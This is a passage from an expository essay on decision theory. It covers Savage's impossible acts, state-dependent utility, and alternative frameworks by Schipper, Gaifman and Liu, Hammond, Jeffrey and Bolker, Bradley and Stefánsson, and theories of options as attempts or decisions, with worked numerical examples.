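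Such a choice probably does not reveal the preferences Savage needed. Suppose a caterer promises in writing to make the cook a good six-egg omelet from the six eggs in the kitchen, whatever state they are in. A cook who understands eggs will expect an omelet if the sixth egg is good and a refund or an argument if it is rotten, so this cook chooses a coherent act by signing. A cook who believes the promise literally does not think that a rotten egg rules out a good omelet, and so has different states in mind from the observer. Schipper concedes that it is unclear how to run experiments with incoherent acts or interpret the results. Logicians' models of "impossible worlds" might represent such acts, but representing an act does not make it possible to offer it to someone.

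### What bets leave undetermined

If the objection succeeds, agents rank only acts that someone could offer. Mr. Smith can still bet money on the operation, because he can receive $50 whether or not his wife survives. But $50 may be worth more to him in one state than in the other. Economists call this state-dependent utility, and it prevents his bets from determining his probabilities.

The same person can be described in two ways using two states, success and failure. In the first description, success and failure each have probability 0.5, and money has the same utility function *u* in both states. In the second, success has probability 0.25 and failure 0.75, but the utility of any sum is 2*u* after success and (2/3)*u* after failure.

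| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability × utility, one description | 0.5 × *u* = 0.5*u* | 0.5 × *u* = 0.5*u* |
| Probability × utility, other description | 0.25 × 2*u* = 0.5*u* | 0.75 × (2/3)*u* = 0.5*u* |

An act that pays *x* after success and *y* after failure has expected utility 0.5*u*(*x*) + 0.5*u*(*y*) under both descriptions. The two descriptions therefore rank all acts the same way, so an agent's choices between bets cannot distinguish them.

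The numbers are not special. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general argument. Start with probabilities *p*(*s*) that are all above zero and replace them with any others, *q*(*s*), that are also above zero. If the utility in each state is multiplied by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*), then

*q*(*s*) · [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] · *u* = *p*(*s*) · *u*,

so every act keeps its expected utility. The most that bets can establish is that the person does not regard either state as impossible. Adding incoherent acts to the list doesn't help, because the products are the same for them too.

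Savage's method could seriously mislead Mrs. Smith. Suppose her husband thinks the operation has a 50% chance of success, but would enjoy each dollar only half as much if she died. He is then indifferent between winning $50 if she lives and winning $100 if she dies. The method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him either way, so it puts his probability of success at 2/3. If nothing at all would matter to him after her death, he will place no value on bets that pay only if the operation fails, and the method will imply that he is certain of success. In both cases his preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so she could not detect the mistake from his bets.

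Some other reactions do break the axioms. Suppose bereavement would make Mr. Smith more cautious, so that the utility of *x* dollars is *x* if his wife lives and √*x* if she dies. He compares a bet on failure, to which he gives a probability of 0.5, with a bet on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can occur only if she lives. With a prize of $100, the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. With a prize of $9, they are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The event he appears to think more probable therefore depends on the size of the prize, which violates P4. Here the observer at least learns that the method has failed, but still doesn't learn what Mr. Smith believes.

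### Why constant acts do not settle the matter

Constant acts were meant to prevent this by giving each consequence a single utility, which Savage applied in every state. If $100 has the same utility whatever happens to Mrs. Smith, its utility cannot be 2*u* after success and (2/3)*u* after failure, and only the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 fit the bets.

A constant act has the same consequence in every state, but this does not show that the consequence is equally valuable in all of them, and neither do state neutrality and P4. Multiplying a person's utilities in one state by a positive number preserves their order and relative spacing, so 2*u* and (2/3)*u* satisfy both axioms as well as *u* does. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni's conclusion that the probabilities are unique only under a convention that utility is the same in every state, and that this convention has no implications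 for choice.

A currency example, which Baccelli adapts from work by the statistician Mark Schervish and colleagues, shows how arbitrary the convention can be. Suppose a euro will be worth $1 in one state and $2 in another, and a trader is indifferent between receiving $100 in the first state and $100 in the second. If utility is proportional to dollars in both states, the trader's probabilities are 1/2 and 1/2. But the same two bets pay €100 in the first state and €50 in the second, so if utility is proportional to euros in both states, the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. A payment of $100 in every state and a payment of €100 in every state are both constant acts, and both are easy to offer. We cannot tell from the trader's choices which has a constant value.

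The convention that a consequence has the same utility in every state is more believable when consequences are described in more detail. "$50 and my wife is alive" already mentions what would make the money more or less valuable, so there is less reason for its utility to vary with the state. But a constant act with that consequence is incoherent, because it would have to yield the consequence even in states where she is dead. The defender of revealed preference therefore allows the constant acts for which equal utility is doubtful and rejects those for which it is plausible. Savage can keep the second kind if he accepts impossible acts, but he still has to assume equal utility, since choices could not test it.

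Mr. Smith can still use his own probabilities and utilities to decide how to bet, and an economist needs only their products to predict his bets. But someone who wants to know what he believes, such as his wife, cannot work it out from those bets. According to Karni and Schmeidler, the economist Kenneth Arrow thought that observation could not uniquely separate tastes from beliefs when tastes depend on the state. He therefore assumed objective probabilities when he studied insurance under those conditions.

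### Measuring belief with impossible choices

Some methods can recover probabilities from choices, but only in special circumstances. One method applies to people who can influence which state occurs. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes the chances of dying on the journey, and so reveals something about the value of being alive that a bet would not. Mr. Smith has no such influence, because he is not performing the operation. Baccelli shows in the 2019 paper that choices can sometimes determine beliefs even when the agent cannot influence the state, if the agent follows certain rules other than expected utility. The argument assumes that the value of money may depend on the state but not also on the act chosen. The problem remains for agents who maximise expected utility.

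Karni and Schmeidler's solution is to ask the agent about lotteries in which the chances of the states are given. Suppose Mr. Smith is indifferent between winning $50 if his wife lives and $100 if she dies. The decision theorist asks him to compare the two prizes again, supposing that her chances are exactly even. If he is still indifferent, he must value money half as much after her death, and his own probability that she will live must be 1/2. If he valued money equally in both states and thought she had a 2/3 chance of living, he would now prefer the $100. The method works as long as his preferences within each state are the same in these lotteries as in his ordinary bets. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, the method cannot recover his probability, but it does show that he has no interest in betting on her death because of grief, not because he is confident she will live.

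Some of these questions correspond to choices he could face if his beliefs changed. The football fan might likewise decide to stay home unless the forecast gives less than a 10% chance of rain, and then act on the forecast. But Karni and Schmeidler's theorem also requires comparisons between lotteries with conflicting chances. Mr. Smith has to compare having $100 with his wife certain to live and having nothing with his wife certain to die. Each situation is possible, but nobody could choose between them, since her survival and her death cannot both be certain. Baccelli therefore says their method involves impossible choices but no impossible options, whereas Savage's involves both.

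## Theories that do without impossible acts

Savage accepted impossible acts because he had no better alternative. Several theorists have since proposed ways to avoid them. Each proposal shrinks or replaces the set of acts the agent has to rank, and then has to recover probabilities and utilities from the preferences that remain.

### Keeping only the coherent acts

Schipper considers the simplest repair, which is to delete every incoherent act. This leaves 4 of the 16 Savage acts in his example of owning or not owning a firm, and 9 of the cook's 36 acts in the omelet problem. An experimenter could offer any of the remaining acts, so a preference between two of them has a clear meaning.

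However, these preferences reveal little about a person's beliefs. In the firm example, all four coherent acts pay $100 in state 1, where both actions yield $100, and nothing in state 4, where neither does, so they differ only in states 2 and 3. A person's choices can show which of those two states they think is more likely, but not how likely they think state 1 or state 4 is.

The cook's choices reveal even less. As with Mr. Smith's bets, an observer can replace the cook's probabilities with others and rescale the utilities to compensate. Savage ruled this out by assuming that a consequence has the same utility in every state, but that assumption doesn't constrain the utilities here, because none of the six consequences can occur in both states.

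A further difficulty arises when a state allows only one consequence. Savage calls a state null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in that state, and he gives null states a probability of zero. All coherent acts agree in state 4 of the firm example, so it is automatically null, even for someone who thinks it very likely that neither action will pay. Schipper objects that the framework forces this result, whereas in Savage's theory the agent's behaviour is supposed to determine whether a state is null.

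This does no harm if the agent maximises expected utility, since a state in which every act has the same consequence adds the same amount to each act's expected utility. It can matter under other rules, such as maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. An agent who follows this rule considers several probability functions and judges each action by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. Schipper constructs a case with two actions and two probability functions, in which utility equals money.

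| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of action A | $132 | $0 | −$36 |
| Payoff of action B | $36 | $60 | −$36 |
| Probability function *p* | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability function *q* | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Action A is worth $32 under *p* and $24 under *q*, and action B is worth $20 under *p* and $30 under *q*. The worst cases are $24 for A and $20 for B, so the agent chooses A. Now suppose the agent ignores state 3, because both actions lose $36 there, and scales up the other probabilities to sum to 1. Action A is then worth $66 under *p* and $44 under *q*, and action B is worth $48 under *p* and $52 under *q*. The worst cases are now $44 for A and $48 for B, so the agent chooses B.

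The choice changes because *p* and *q* give state 3 different probabilities. Removing state 3 raises the other states' probabilities by a half under *p* but by only a third under *q*. This favours B, whose worst case is under *p*.

Schipper also considers keeping only the states in which every consequence is possible. All acts are then coherent, but this requires assuming, without evidence from the agent's choices, that the deleted states have probability zero. The restriction leaves states 2 and 3 in the firm example and no states in the omelet problem.

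### Two constant acts instead of one for every consequence

Peter Fishburn, who wrote a standard treatment of Savage's theory in 1970, noticed that two states might have no possible consequence in common. He knew of no axioms that allowed for this and left the problem open. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu 2015) offers a solution for acts with finitely many consequences. It replaces the constant act assumption with the much weaker assumption that there are two constant acts, one of which the agent prefers to the other.

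The theorem gives a utility to every feasible consequence. A consequence is feasible if at least one act produces it in some event that is not null. All six consequences in the omelet problem are feasible, although none of them can occur in every state.

The proof begins like Savage's, by using bets between two constant consequences to measure probability. Suppose a neighbour will take all six eggs, whatever their condition, and pay the cook either nothing or $20. Let giving the eggs away have a utility of 0 and selling them for $20 a utility of 1. The cook's choices between bets on the egg and bets on coin tosses show that the cook assigns a probability of 0.9 to the egg being good.

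The next step departs from Savage. To find the utility of a six-egg omelet, take the act that produces one if the egg is good and gives the eggs away if it is rotten. This requires no miracle. The cook compares it with a bet that sells the eggs for $20 if a series of coin tosses falls within some set of sequences, and gives them away otherwise. Suppose the cook is indifferent when that set has a probability of 0.45. The act yields the omelet with a probability of 0.9, so the omelet's utility is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. In general,

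*u*(*x*) = P(*E*) / P(*A*),

where *A* is the event in which the act yields *x*, and *E* is the event on which the cook would have to bet to be equally well off. A five-egg omelet with nothing wasted is possible only if the egg is rotten. If the cook finds that prospect exactly as good as a 4% chance of $20, the omelet's utility is 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4. These are the utilities from the original omelet table divided by 20, so the saucer still comes out best.

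The theorem still requires the agent to rank any act that combines parts of other acts. But combining coherent acts never produces an incoherent one, because the new act gives each state a consequence that one of the original acts gave it. The cook's three actions and the neighbour's two offers allow five consequences in each condition of the egg. Without the coin tosses, they generate 5 × 5 = 25 acts, while Savage's theory would require the agent to rank all 8 × 8 = 64.

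The theorem does not cover every act with infinitely many consequences. Savage was not persuaded by the argument that nobody needs such acts because quantities like the length of a human life have only finitely many possible values when rounded to the nearest second. He thought the same argument would make infinite sets irrelevant to all applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that Savage's theory is meant to provide a philosophical foundation for probability, and that handling choices among finitely many options with finitely many consequences is enough for that purpose. Their method also extends to some acts with an endless list of separate consequences, but not to acts whose consequences vary continuously.

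They reject the easier solution of replacing every consequence with an equivalent sum of money. This would remove the impossible acts, because a person can receive money whether the egg is good or rotten. But much of the appeal of Savage's theory is that it can evaluate things like omelets and swims without first putting a price on them.

A less obvious drawback is that the measurement depends entirely on the two constant acts. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, point out that theorems of this kind give a unique probability only relative to a choice of what counts as constant. Suppose the two constant consequences are winning $50 and winning nothing, and Mr. Smith would value money half as much if his wife died. The method then underestimates the probability he gives to her death, and compensates by doubling the utility of anything else that could happen only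 after it. Gaifman and Liu's theory does without Savage's impossible acts, but it still assumes that some prizes are worth the same in every state.

### A separate set of consequences for each state

Another approach gives up the common list of consequences. Schipper traces this approach to work by John Pratt, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1964, which Fishburn later developed. Hammond (1997), in *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains*, argues that a common list makes no sense when there is a risk of death or serious injury, because a dead person cannot enjoy the consequences available to a living one.

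Each state therefore has its own set of possible consequences, and an act selects one member of each set. The omelet problem has three consequences for a good egg and three for a rotten one, which gives nine acts. These are the same nine coherent acts as before, and the cook's preferences among them still fit any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Dreze and Rustichini, who survey theories of this type, suggest turning to hypothetical preferences instead.

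Hammond's version attaches hypothetical probabilities to the states and even lets the agent make hypothetical choices of those probabilities. The cook could imagine drawing the sixth egg from one of several cartons, each with a known proportion of good eggs. Suppose the cook is indifferent between these prospects:

- a good egg for certain and a six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, or an egg from a carton with 95% good eggs, broken straight into the bowl
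- a rotten egg for certain and a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, or an egg from a carton with 75% good eggs, broken straight into the bowl

If a six-egg omelet without a saucer to wash has a utility of 10 and getting no omelet has a utility of 0, these answers give utilities of 9.5 and 7.5. The utilities put the consequences of a good egg and a rotten egg on the same scale, which no ranking of the nine acts could do.

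The actual egg's probability then follows from an ordinary preference. Suppose the cook is indifferent between using the bowl and using a saucer that would fail to save the omelet 40% of the time if the egg were rotten. The bowl is better by 0.5 if the egg is good, and the saucer is better by 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5 if it is rotten. The cook must therefore think the egg is nine times as likely to be good as rotten, so the probability that it is good is 0.9.

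This method assumes that the agent has a single preference ranking over lotteries whose prizes can be consequences from any state, and that the agent's preferences within each state agree with that ranking (Hammond 2022, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*). This "generalized" state independence replaces Savage's requirement that the agent rank the same consequences in the same order in every state. It is less demanding in that no act has to produce a consequence in a state where that consequence is impossible, but it still requires the agent to compare consequences that could never be alternatives in the same state.

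An experimenter with enough cartons could turn the hypothetical choices about eggs into real ones, but nobody could do this for Mrs. Smith's operation. The approach therefore shares the main drawback of the lotteries that Karni and Schmeidler used. *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* (Wakker 1987) extends a related method from lotteries to consequences that vary continuously, such as amounts of money. This makes the prizes simpler, but the method still relies on preferences under hypothetical probabilities.

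*State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) extends Savage's expected utility to agents whose utilities depend on the state. An economist who refuses to ask hypothetical questions can still use a theory of this type to predict choices without separating probability from utility.

Hammond's theory has other drawbacks. His 2022 argument for expected utility is that a rational agent avoids consequences he could predict he would regret. The argument applies to every finite decision tree that can be built from the given states and consequences, so the agent needs a plan for a vast number of situations he will never face, though none of them contains an incoherent act. The theory also excludes states with zero probability. Schipper notes that the earlier theories with separate sets of consequences need at least two consequences in every state. Those theories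 would have to leave out a state in which the patient dies whatever the surgeon does and nothing else is at stake.

### Acts as propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a more radical change in 1965. He replaced acts, states and consequences with propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. An act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. The agent has beliefs about all these propositions and also finds them more or less desirable. The desirability of a proposition *p* is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given *p*:

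Des(*p*) = Σ Des(*pᵢ*) · P(*pᵢ* | *p*),

where the propositions *pᵢ* divide *p* into cases that exclude each other and together cover it. For "I break the egg into the bowl", the cases are a good egg and a rotten one. If the act tells the cook nothing about the egg, its desirability is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0, the same as in Savage's theory.

The formula also applies to propositions the agent does not control. Suppose the cook is equally likely to use the bowl or the saucer, whatever the condition of the egg, and will not throw the egg away. The desirability of "the egg is good" is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9.5 = 9.75, and that of "the egg is rotten" is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75. These numbers measure how welcome each piece of news would be.

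Jeffrey's theory also removes the requirement that the states be independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit smoking, who might want to use the length of their life as the state. Savage's theory does not allow this, because smoking makes a short life more likely. The smoker would instead have to use states that describe how their body would react to smoking. In Jeffrey's theory the smoker can use the length of their life, because its probability may differ from one act to another.

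The agent ranks only propositions to which she gives a probability above zero, including combinations formed with "and", "or" and "not". She gives zero probability to "The egg is rotten and I make a good six-egg omelet with it", so she does not have to rank it. The same rule also excludes acts that she is certain she will not perform, even if she could perform them, which causes other problems.

Without constant acts, the theory needs another way to compare probabilities. It uses an axiom called impartiality, which Jeffrey admitted "is there because we need it". Suppose two propositions exclude each other and are equally desirable, say with a desirability of 0, and a third excludes both and has a desirability of 10. If the agent is indifferent between "the first or the third" and "the second or the third", she must find the first two equally probable. If the three instead had probabilities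 of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, the combinations would have desirabilities of 10 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 5 and 10 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 4. The second combination is less desirable because the proposition with a desirability of 0 has more weight in the average.

The other main axiom, averaging, requires that "*p* or *q*" be neither better than both *p* and *q* nor worse than both when *p* and *q* are mutually exclusive. In 1966 the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that, under some further conditions, preferences that satisfy these axioms maximise desirability relative to some probability function. One of these conditions is that the agent can always divide a proposition into smaller possibilities, for example by adding the result of another coin toss.

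The probability function is usually not unique. Suppose a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0. For a suitable number *c*, one can replace the agent's probabilities and desirabilities with

P\*(*p*) = P(*p*) · (1 + *c* · Des(*p*)) and Des\*(*p*) = Des(*p*) / (1 + *c* · Des(*p*)).

The new desirabilities rank all propositions in the same order as the old ones, as long as 1 + *c* · Des(*p*) is above zero for every proposition *p*. For example, if *c* = 0.2, this condition holds for an agent who gives every proposition a desirability above −5.

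| | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, one description | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Desirability, one description | 3 | −2 |
| Probability, other description | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Desirability, other description | 1.875 | −3.33 |

Both descriptions fit the same preferences, but they disagree about whether the egg is more likely to be good or rotten. Every such replacement fails only if the agent's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this may be a main reason why economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory.

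The philosopher James Joyce sees no defect in a theory that leaves the probability function non-unique, because he does not expect preferences alone to determine beliefs. Anyone who wants a unique function can add axioms about which propositions the agent finds more probable. In 1998 Bradley instead obtained uniqueness by having the agent also rank conditional propositions, such as "if the egg is good, I will make an omelet".

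Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, accepts that the lack of uniqueness may not be a serious problem but raises others. Many philosophers use representation theorems to explain belief in terms of behaviour. Savage's preferences suit that project because they are supposed to be dispositions to choose. Jeffrey's preferences are attitudes about which propositions the agent would rather have true. These are already mental, so a theory that starts from them does not explain the mental in terms of anything else.

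Elliott adds that Jeffrey's theorem does not settle which propositions the agent has beliefs about. A set that includes every possible proposition is probably too large, and nothing in the theorem shows that a smaller set matches the agent's actual beliefs. Jeffrey's approach also has very few theorems for agents who do not maximise expected utility, whereas Savage's has many. Elliott's own objection to Savage's theorem is that it gives probabilities only to sets of states, and so omits the agent's beliefs about acts and their consequences. Jeffrey's theory can include those beliefs, which answers part of this objection.

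A recent defence of the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, under the name "subjective naturalism", relies on the same advantage. It treats the agent as part of the physical world and holds that a theory of choice should be able to represent everything she can think about, including her own acts, and should not make her rank anything she considers impossible. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory can meet both requirements, while Savage's theory meets neither.

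This is a good argument for using propositions, but a list of the propositions that an agent finds possible does not identify which of them she controls. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that agents in Jeffrey's theory seem to assess their own options from a third-person perspective. Defenders of subjective naturalism accept that the framework leaves open which decision rule the agent should use, and one of them thinks it needs additions to represent how an agent comes to see herself as in control of something.

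### Valuing what might have been

Jeffrey's theory does not contain the sure-thing principle, so one might expect it to accommodate the popular choices in the Allais problem: a certain $2,400 over the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, and a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. If only the money matters, the first preference implies that

0.34 · Des($2,400) > 0.33 · Des($2,500) + 0.01 · Des($0),

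and the second implies the opposite. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, conclude that dropping the sure-thing principle is not enough. One must also drop an assumption they call ethical actualism, which is that the value of what happens does not depend on what would have happened otherwise.

Bradley and Stefánsson add counterfactuals to the propositions that the agent ranks. In Jeffrey's theory, a fully detailed possibility is a single possible world, meaning a complete way things could be. They replace it with a list of worlds. One is the actual world, and each of the others is the world that would be actual if some supposition were true. The conditional propositions that Bradley added in 1998 would not work here, because they are uninformative to an agent who is certain that the "if" clause is false, and regret concerns exactly those cases.

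Suppose someone takes the gamble in the first Allais choice and wins nothing. The relevant proposition is that the person won nothing and would have been guaranteed a prize by choosing otherwise. Someone who wins nothing in the second choice had no guaranteed prize to turn down, so a person can find winning nothing worse in the first choice than in the second. For illustration, let the desirabilities be 24 for $2,400, 25 for $2,500, −20 for winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed prize, and 0 for winning nothing otherwise.

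| Option | Value if only money matters | Value if the lost guarantee also matters |
|---|---|---|
| Certain $2,400 | 24.00 | 24.00 |
| Gamble that may pay nothing | 24.09 | 23.89 |
| 34% chance of $2,400 | 8.16 | 8.16 |
| 33% chance of $2,500 | 8.25 | 8.25 |

The last column gives both popular preferences. Describing the loss this way creates an impossible constant act in Savage's theory but not in this one, because here the person has to rank only possible propositions.

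The same method deals with a problem from the economist Peter Diamond. Ann and Bob have an equal claim to a single kidney, and many people would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. If only the result matters, the coin toss cannot be better than both alternatives, because its value is an average of theirs. But the value of Bob's receiving the kidney may depend on whether Ann would have received it if the coin had landed the other way. Bradley and Stefánsson consider it an advantage that the method treats regret and fairness in the same way. Redescribing consequences in the usual way would require a separate label for each and would not explain what makes a lottery fair or a loss regrettable.

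They apply Bolker's theorem to the larger set of propositions to obtain probabilities and desirabilities. They show that the result reduces to expected utility only if the agent accepts both ethical actualism and a form of separability, on which the value of what would happen under one supposition is independent of what would happen under another. They argue that this separability condition is too strong, because it implies that beliefs about what would happen under the two suppositions must also be independent. Suppose a prize is in exactly one of two boxes. If you learn that you would win by opening the left box, you can infer that you would not win by opening the right one, and it would be absurd to call that inference irrational.

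Their theory requires the agent to have more beliefs than Jeffrey's does, since she needs probabilities for what would have happened as well as for what will. It also relies on a disputed account of counterfactuals. For example, philosophers disagree about whether a true supposition must lead to the actual world. The account also provides no worlds for a contradictory supposition, so the theory cannot determine what would follow from sharing six whole eggs equally among four guests.

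It is also less clear that the theory avoids excusing every possible choice. Bradley and Stefánsson answer this worry by requiring preferences over all propositions, including counterfactual ones, to obey Bolker's axioms. These axioms limit how preferences fit together, but they do not determine which lost opportunities it is reasonable to care about. Someone who considered getting $2,400 worse whenever a stranger would have won it on another ticket could also satisfy them.

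### What each repair costs

| Repair | What the agent ranks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only coherent acts | Acts that someone could offer | Choices may not determine probabilities, and states with one consequence become null |
| Use two constant acts | Acts with finitely many consequences | Two prizes must have the same value in every state |
| Give each state its own consequences | Coherent acts and lotteries with hypothetical probabilities | Some of the choices may be impossible to offer |
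| Treat acts as propositions | Propositions the agent thinks possible | Preferences usually fit more than one probability function |
| Add counterfactuals | Possible propositions, including what would have happened | The agent needs many more beliefs, and the theory needs an account of counterfactuals |

Someone who only wants to make a decision loses little by adopting any of these repairs. The cook already has probabilities and utilities, and can use them to choose the saucer without ranking impossible acts. Jeffrey's theory is the most natural choice here, and its extension is useful if regret or fairness matters.

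Measuring someone else's beliefs is harder. Mrs. Smith cannot learn what her husband believes from coherent bets alone. Two constant acts would solve her problem if he cared about something whose value did not depend on her survival, but she would have to find out what it was. Hammond's method requires him to imagine choosing her odds. Jeffrey's theory may leave several probabilities open. She could choose between them by asking him which outcome he thinks more likely, but Savage hoped to avoid that kind of direct question.

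## Acts the agent may turn out unable to perform

A theory without impossible acts still needs a list of the agent's options, and agents are often unsure what belongs on it. Suppose someone is standing in front of a safe and does not know its six-digit code. The contents are worth 10,000 to her, a wrong code sets off an alarm that costs her 1, and walking away is worth 0. If her decision table has a row for "enter the right code", that row scores 10,000 and beats everything else. But she would have to pick one of a million codes, and any code she picks is worth

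0.000001 × 10,000 − 0.999999 × 1 ≈ −0.99,

so she should walk away.

Someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe can, in one sense, still enter the right code. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, points out that nothing in the person's body, mind or surroundings prevents her from opening the safe. She can enter any code, and one of them is right.

In other cases, it is uncertain whether the agent can perform the act. Suppose a hiker is considering leaping across a ravine. Reaching the far side is worth 100, falling in is worth −200, and walking round is worth 20. She thinks she has a 0.6 chance of making it. The act "leap across" has an expected value of 100, because someone who leaps across does not fall in. Trying to leap across has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−200) = −20. She should walk round unless her chance of success is above about 0.73.

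The value of the completed act leaves out the chance of failure, as it did for the trip to the cinema during a possible bus strike. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, makes the same point about a hiker who doubts that she can ford a creek. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, derives the even stranger result that someone who slightly suspects she is paralysed would have a reason to raise her arms, because "I raise my arms" rules out paralysis.

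Defining options as whatever the agent can make true does not help. Lewis's definition adds that options must divide up all the possibilities between them, and Schwarz argues that this excludes too much. "I leap across" implies that the hiker is strong enough. If it is an option, some other option has to cover the possibility that she is too weak, which a strong hiker cannot make true. In many ordinary situations, nothing meets Lewis's definition.

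### Options as attempts

Decision analysts usually replace "leap across" with "try to leap across". Pollock agrees that the original row depends on the false assumption that agents can infallibly perform the acts they choose among, which he calls "action omnipotence". This assumption fails even for simple movements. Suppose you will get $10 for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes' time or $100 for wiggling your right one, which is paralysed and may not recover in time. Trying to wiggle the right finger is the better choice only if its chance of recovering is above 0.1.

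But people cannot always try to perform an act. Pollock imagines throwing a block into an incinerator and then asking you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying. If the burning was a trick and you fell for it, you still couldn't try, although someone else could paint the block. What you can try depends on what you believe when the time comes to act, and when you choose, you may not know what you will believe then.

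Pollock therefore looks for a better measure. Multiplying the value of success by its probability gives the leap a score of 0.6 × 100 = 60, which wrongly ranks it above walking round because the calculation ignores the possible fall. Multiplying the value of trying by the probability of being able to try also fails. Suppose you will receive $10 whatever you do. Act A would add $10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Act B would certainly add $1. The products are 0.5 × $20 = $10 for A and 1 × $11 = $11 for B, so this measure favours B, although A adds $5 on average and B adds only $1.

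The measure should therefore count only what trying adds to doing nothing. It must also compare the two in situations where the agent is able to try. Otherwise, twirling a $20 bill that you have a one-in-a-million chance of winning would seem to add $20, because only a winner can try it. Pollock's formula is

utility(*A*) = P(can try *A*) × [V(try *A*) − V(do nothing, given that one can try *A*)],

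where V is expected value. He proves that it ranks acts in the same order as policies of the form "try *A* if you can, and otherwise do nothing".

If doing nothing is worth 0 and the hiker is sure she can try, the leap scores −20. Entering a code scores −0.99. The formula also covers doubts about whether she can try. If she had a 0.9 chance of clearing the ravine, trying would be worth 70. But if there were only a 0.25 chance that the ledge she needs for her run-up was still there, the leap would score 17.5 and she should walk round.

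An attempt's score depends on what the agent expects to happen, even if she is wrong about her abilities. A hiker's attempt to clear the ravine scores 100 if she is certain that she can clear it but would in fact fall, and −200 if she is certain that she would fall but would in fact clear it. Pollock himself prefers probabilities based only on justified beliefs, so groundless confidence would not raise the score. He stipulates a score of 0 when an agent is certain that she can't even try.

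Mullen gives a counterexample to Pollock's formula. Brenda is hiking and comes to a creek. Fording it and continuing the hike is worth 10, and going home is worth 0. She thinks there is a 50% chance that a demon will strike her down just as she is about to decide to ford it, an outcome worth −50. The formula gives fording the creek a value of 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5, because it assumes that Brenda safely does nothing if she can't try. But the actual expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20, so she should go home.

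Pollock could reply that Brenda has already begun to try when the demon strikes. Mullen considers similar replies that treat an earlier mental act as the option, and answers that the demon could strike before that act too. Brenda only has to suspect that something would stop her, so the demon need not exist. A fear of water might also keep her from deciding to ford the creek.

### Options as decisions

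Hedden proposes that an agent's options at a given moment are the decisions she can make at that moment. He argues from three requirements: an agent must be able to take each of her options, she must believe that she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. To support the last requirement, he imagines two hikers with the same beliefs and desires who each come to a creek, but only one of them is able to ford it. It would be bizarre to predict that one will ford the creek while the other turns straight back, or to criticise only one of them if both go home.

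Deciding to leap the ravine scores −20 if it leads the hiker to try. Deciding to enter the right code leads to entering some code or other, and scores −0.99. Deciding to leap scores 100 if the hiker is wrongly certain of clearing the ravine.

If she is wrongly certain of falling, the result depends on what it takes to make a decision. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that people can decide to do anything except what they believe they would fail to do. On that view, the hiker can't decide to leap across, so the table has no row for that decision. Some interpret the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe as allowing any decision at all. On this reading, a prisoner could decide not to betray his comrades while knowing that he will crack under torture. The hiker could likewise decide to leap, and the decision would score −200.

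Pollock objects that a decision can have irrelevant consequences. His decision to run for Congress might anger his wife and make him feel guilty, although by the time he ran she might be excited. Hedden counts such consequences as relevant. In his example, you would like to skip church but believe that God punishes people who decide to skip it and spares those who oversleep. If the option were "stay at home", the chance of oversleeping would make it look safer than it is for someone who is deliberating. Hedden's view seems right, because a candidate who decides to run has to live with the anger as well as the later excitement.

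Demons are a more serious problem, because whether one is present does not depend on the agent's beliefs and desires. Hedden replies that if a demon stands ready to block an agent's decision, the demands of rationality do not apply to her. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, objects with the case of a man who could invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop him from deciding to jump, but would not interfere with the other two decisions. Buying the tickets would still be irrational, so the demands of rationality do apply to him.

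Hedden later limited the exemption to cases where the demon would block the option that looks best. Koon then replaced the angel with an imp who blocks only the decision to invest. In this case, it would still be irrational to choose the woodchipper over the tickets.

Koon also argues that nobody could have any options if Hedden's requirements were correct. Any agent could have a duplicate in exactly the same mental state who is about to be killed by a bus. The duplicate has no time to carry out a decision, so she has no options. If people in the same mental state must have the same options, the original agent has none either. So if anyone has options, either options do not have to be things the agent can do, or they do not depend only on her mental state.

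### Mullen's version: do as much as you can

Mullen drops the requirement that agents be able to take their options. For Mullen, an agent's options are the decisions she is certain she can make, and she ought to do as much as she can of the best one. Mullen gives the example of Barry, who is certain that he can pull any of three levers. The first pays the most, but a demon will strike him down just before he pulls it. Barry ought to try to pull that lever. If the demon would stop him from even deciding to pull it, there is nothing he ought to do.

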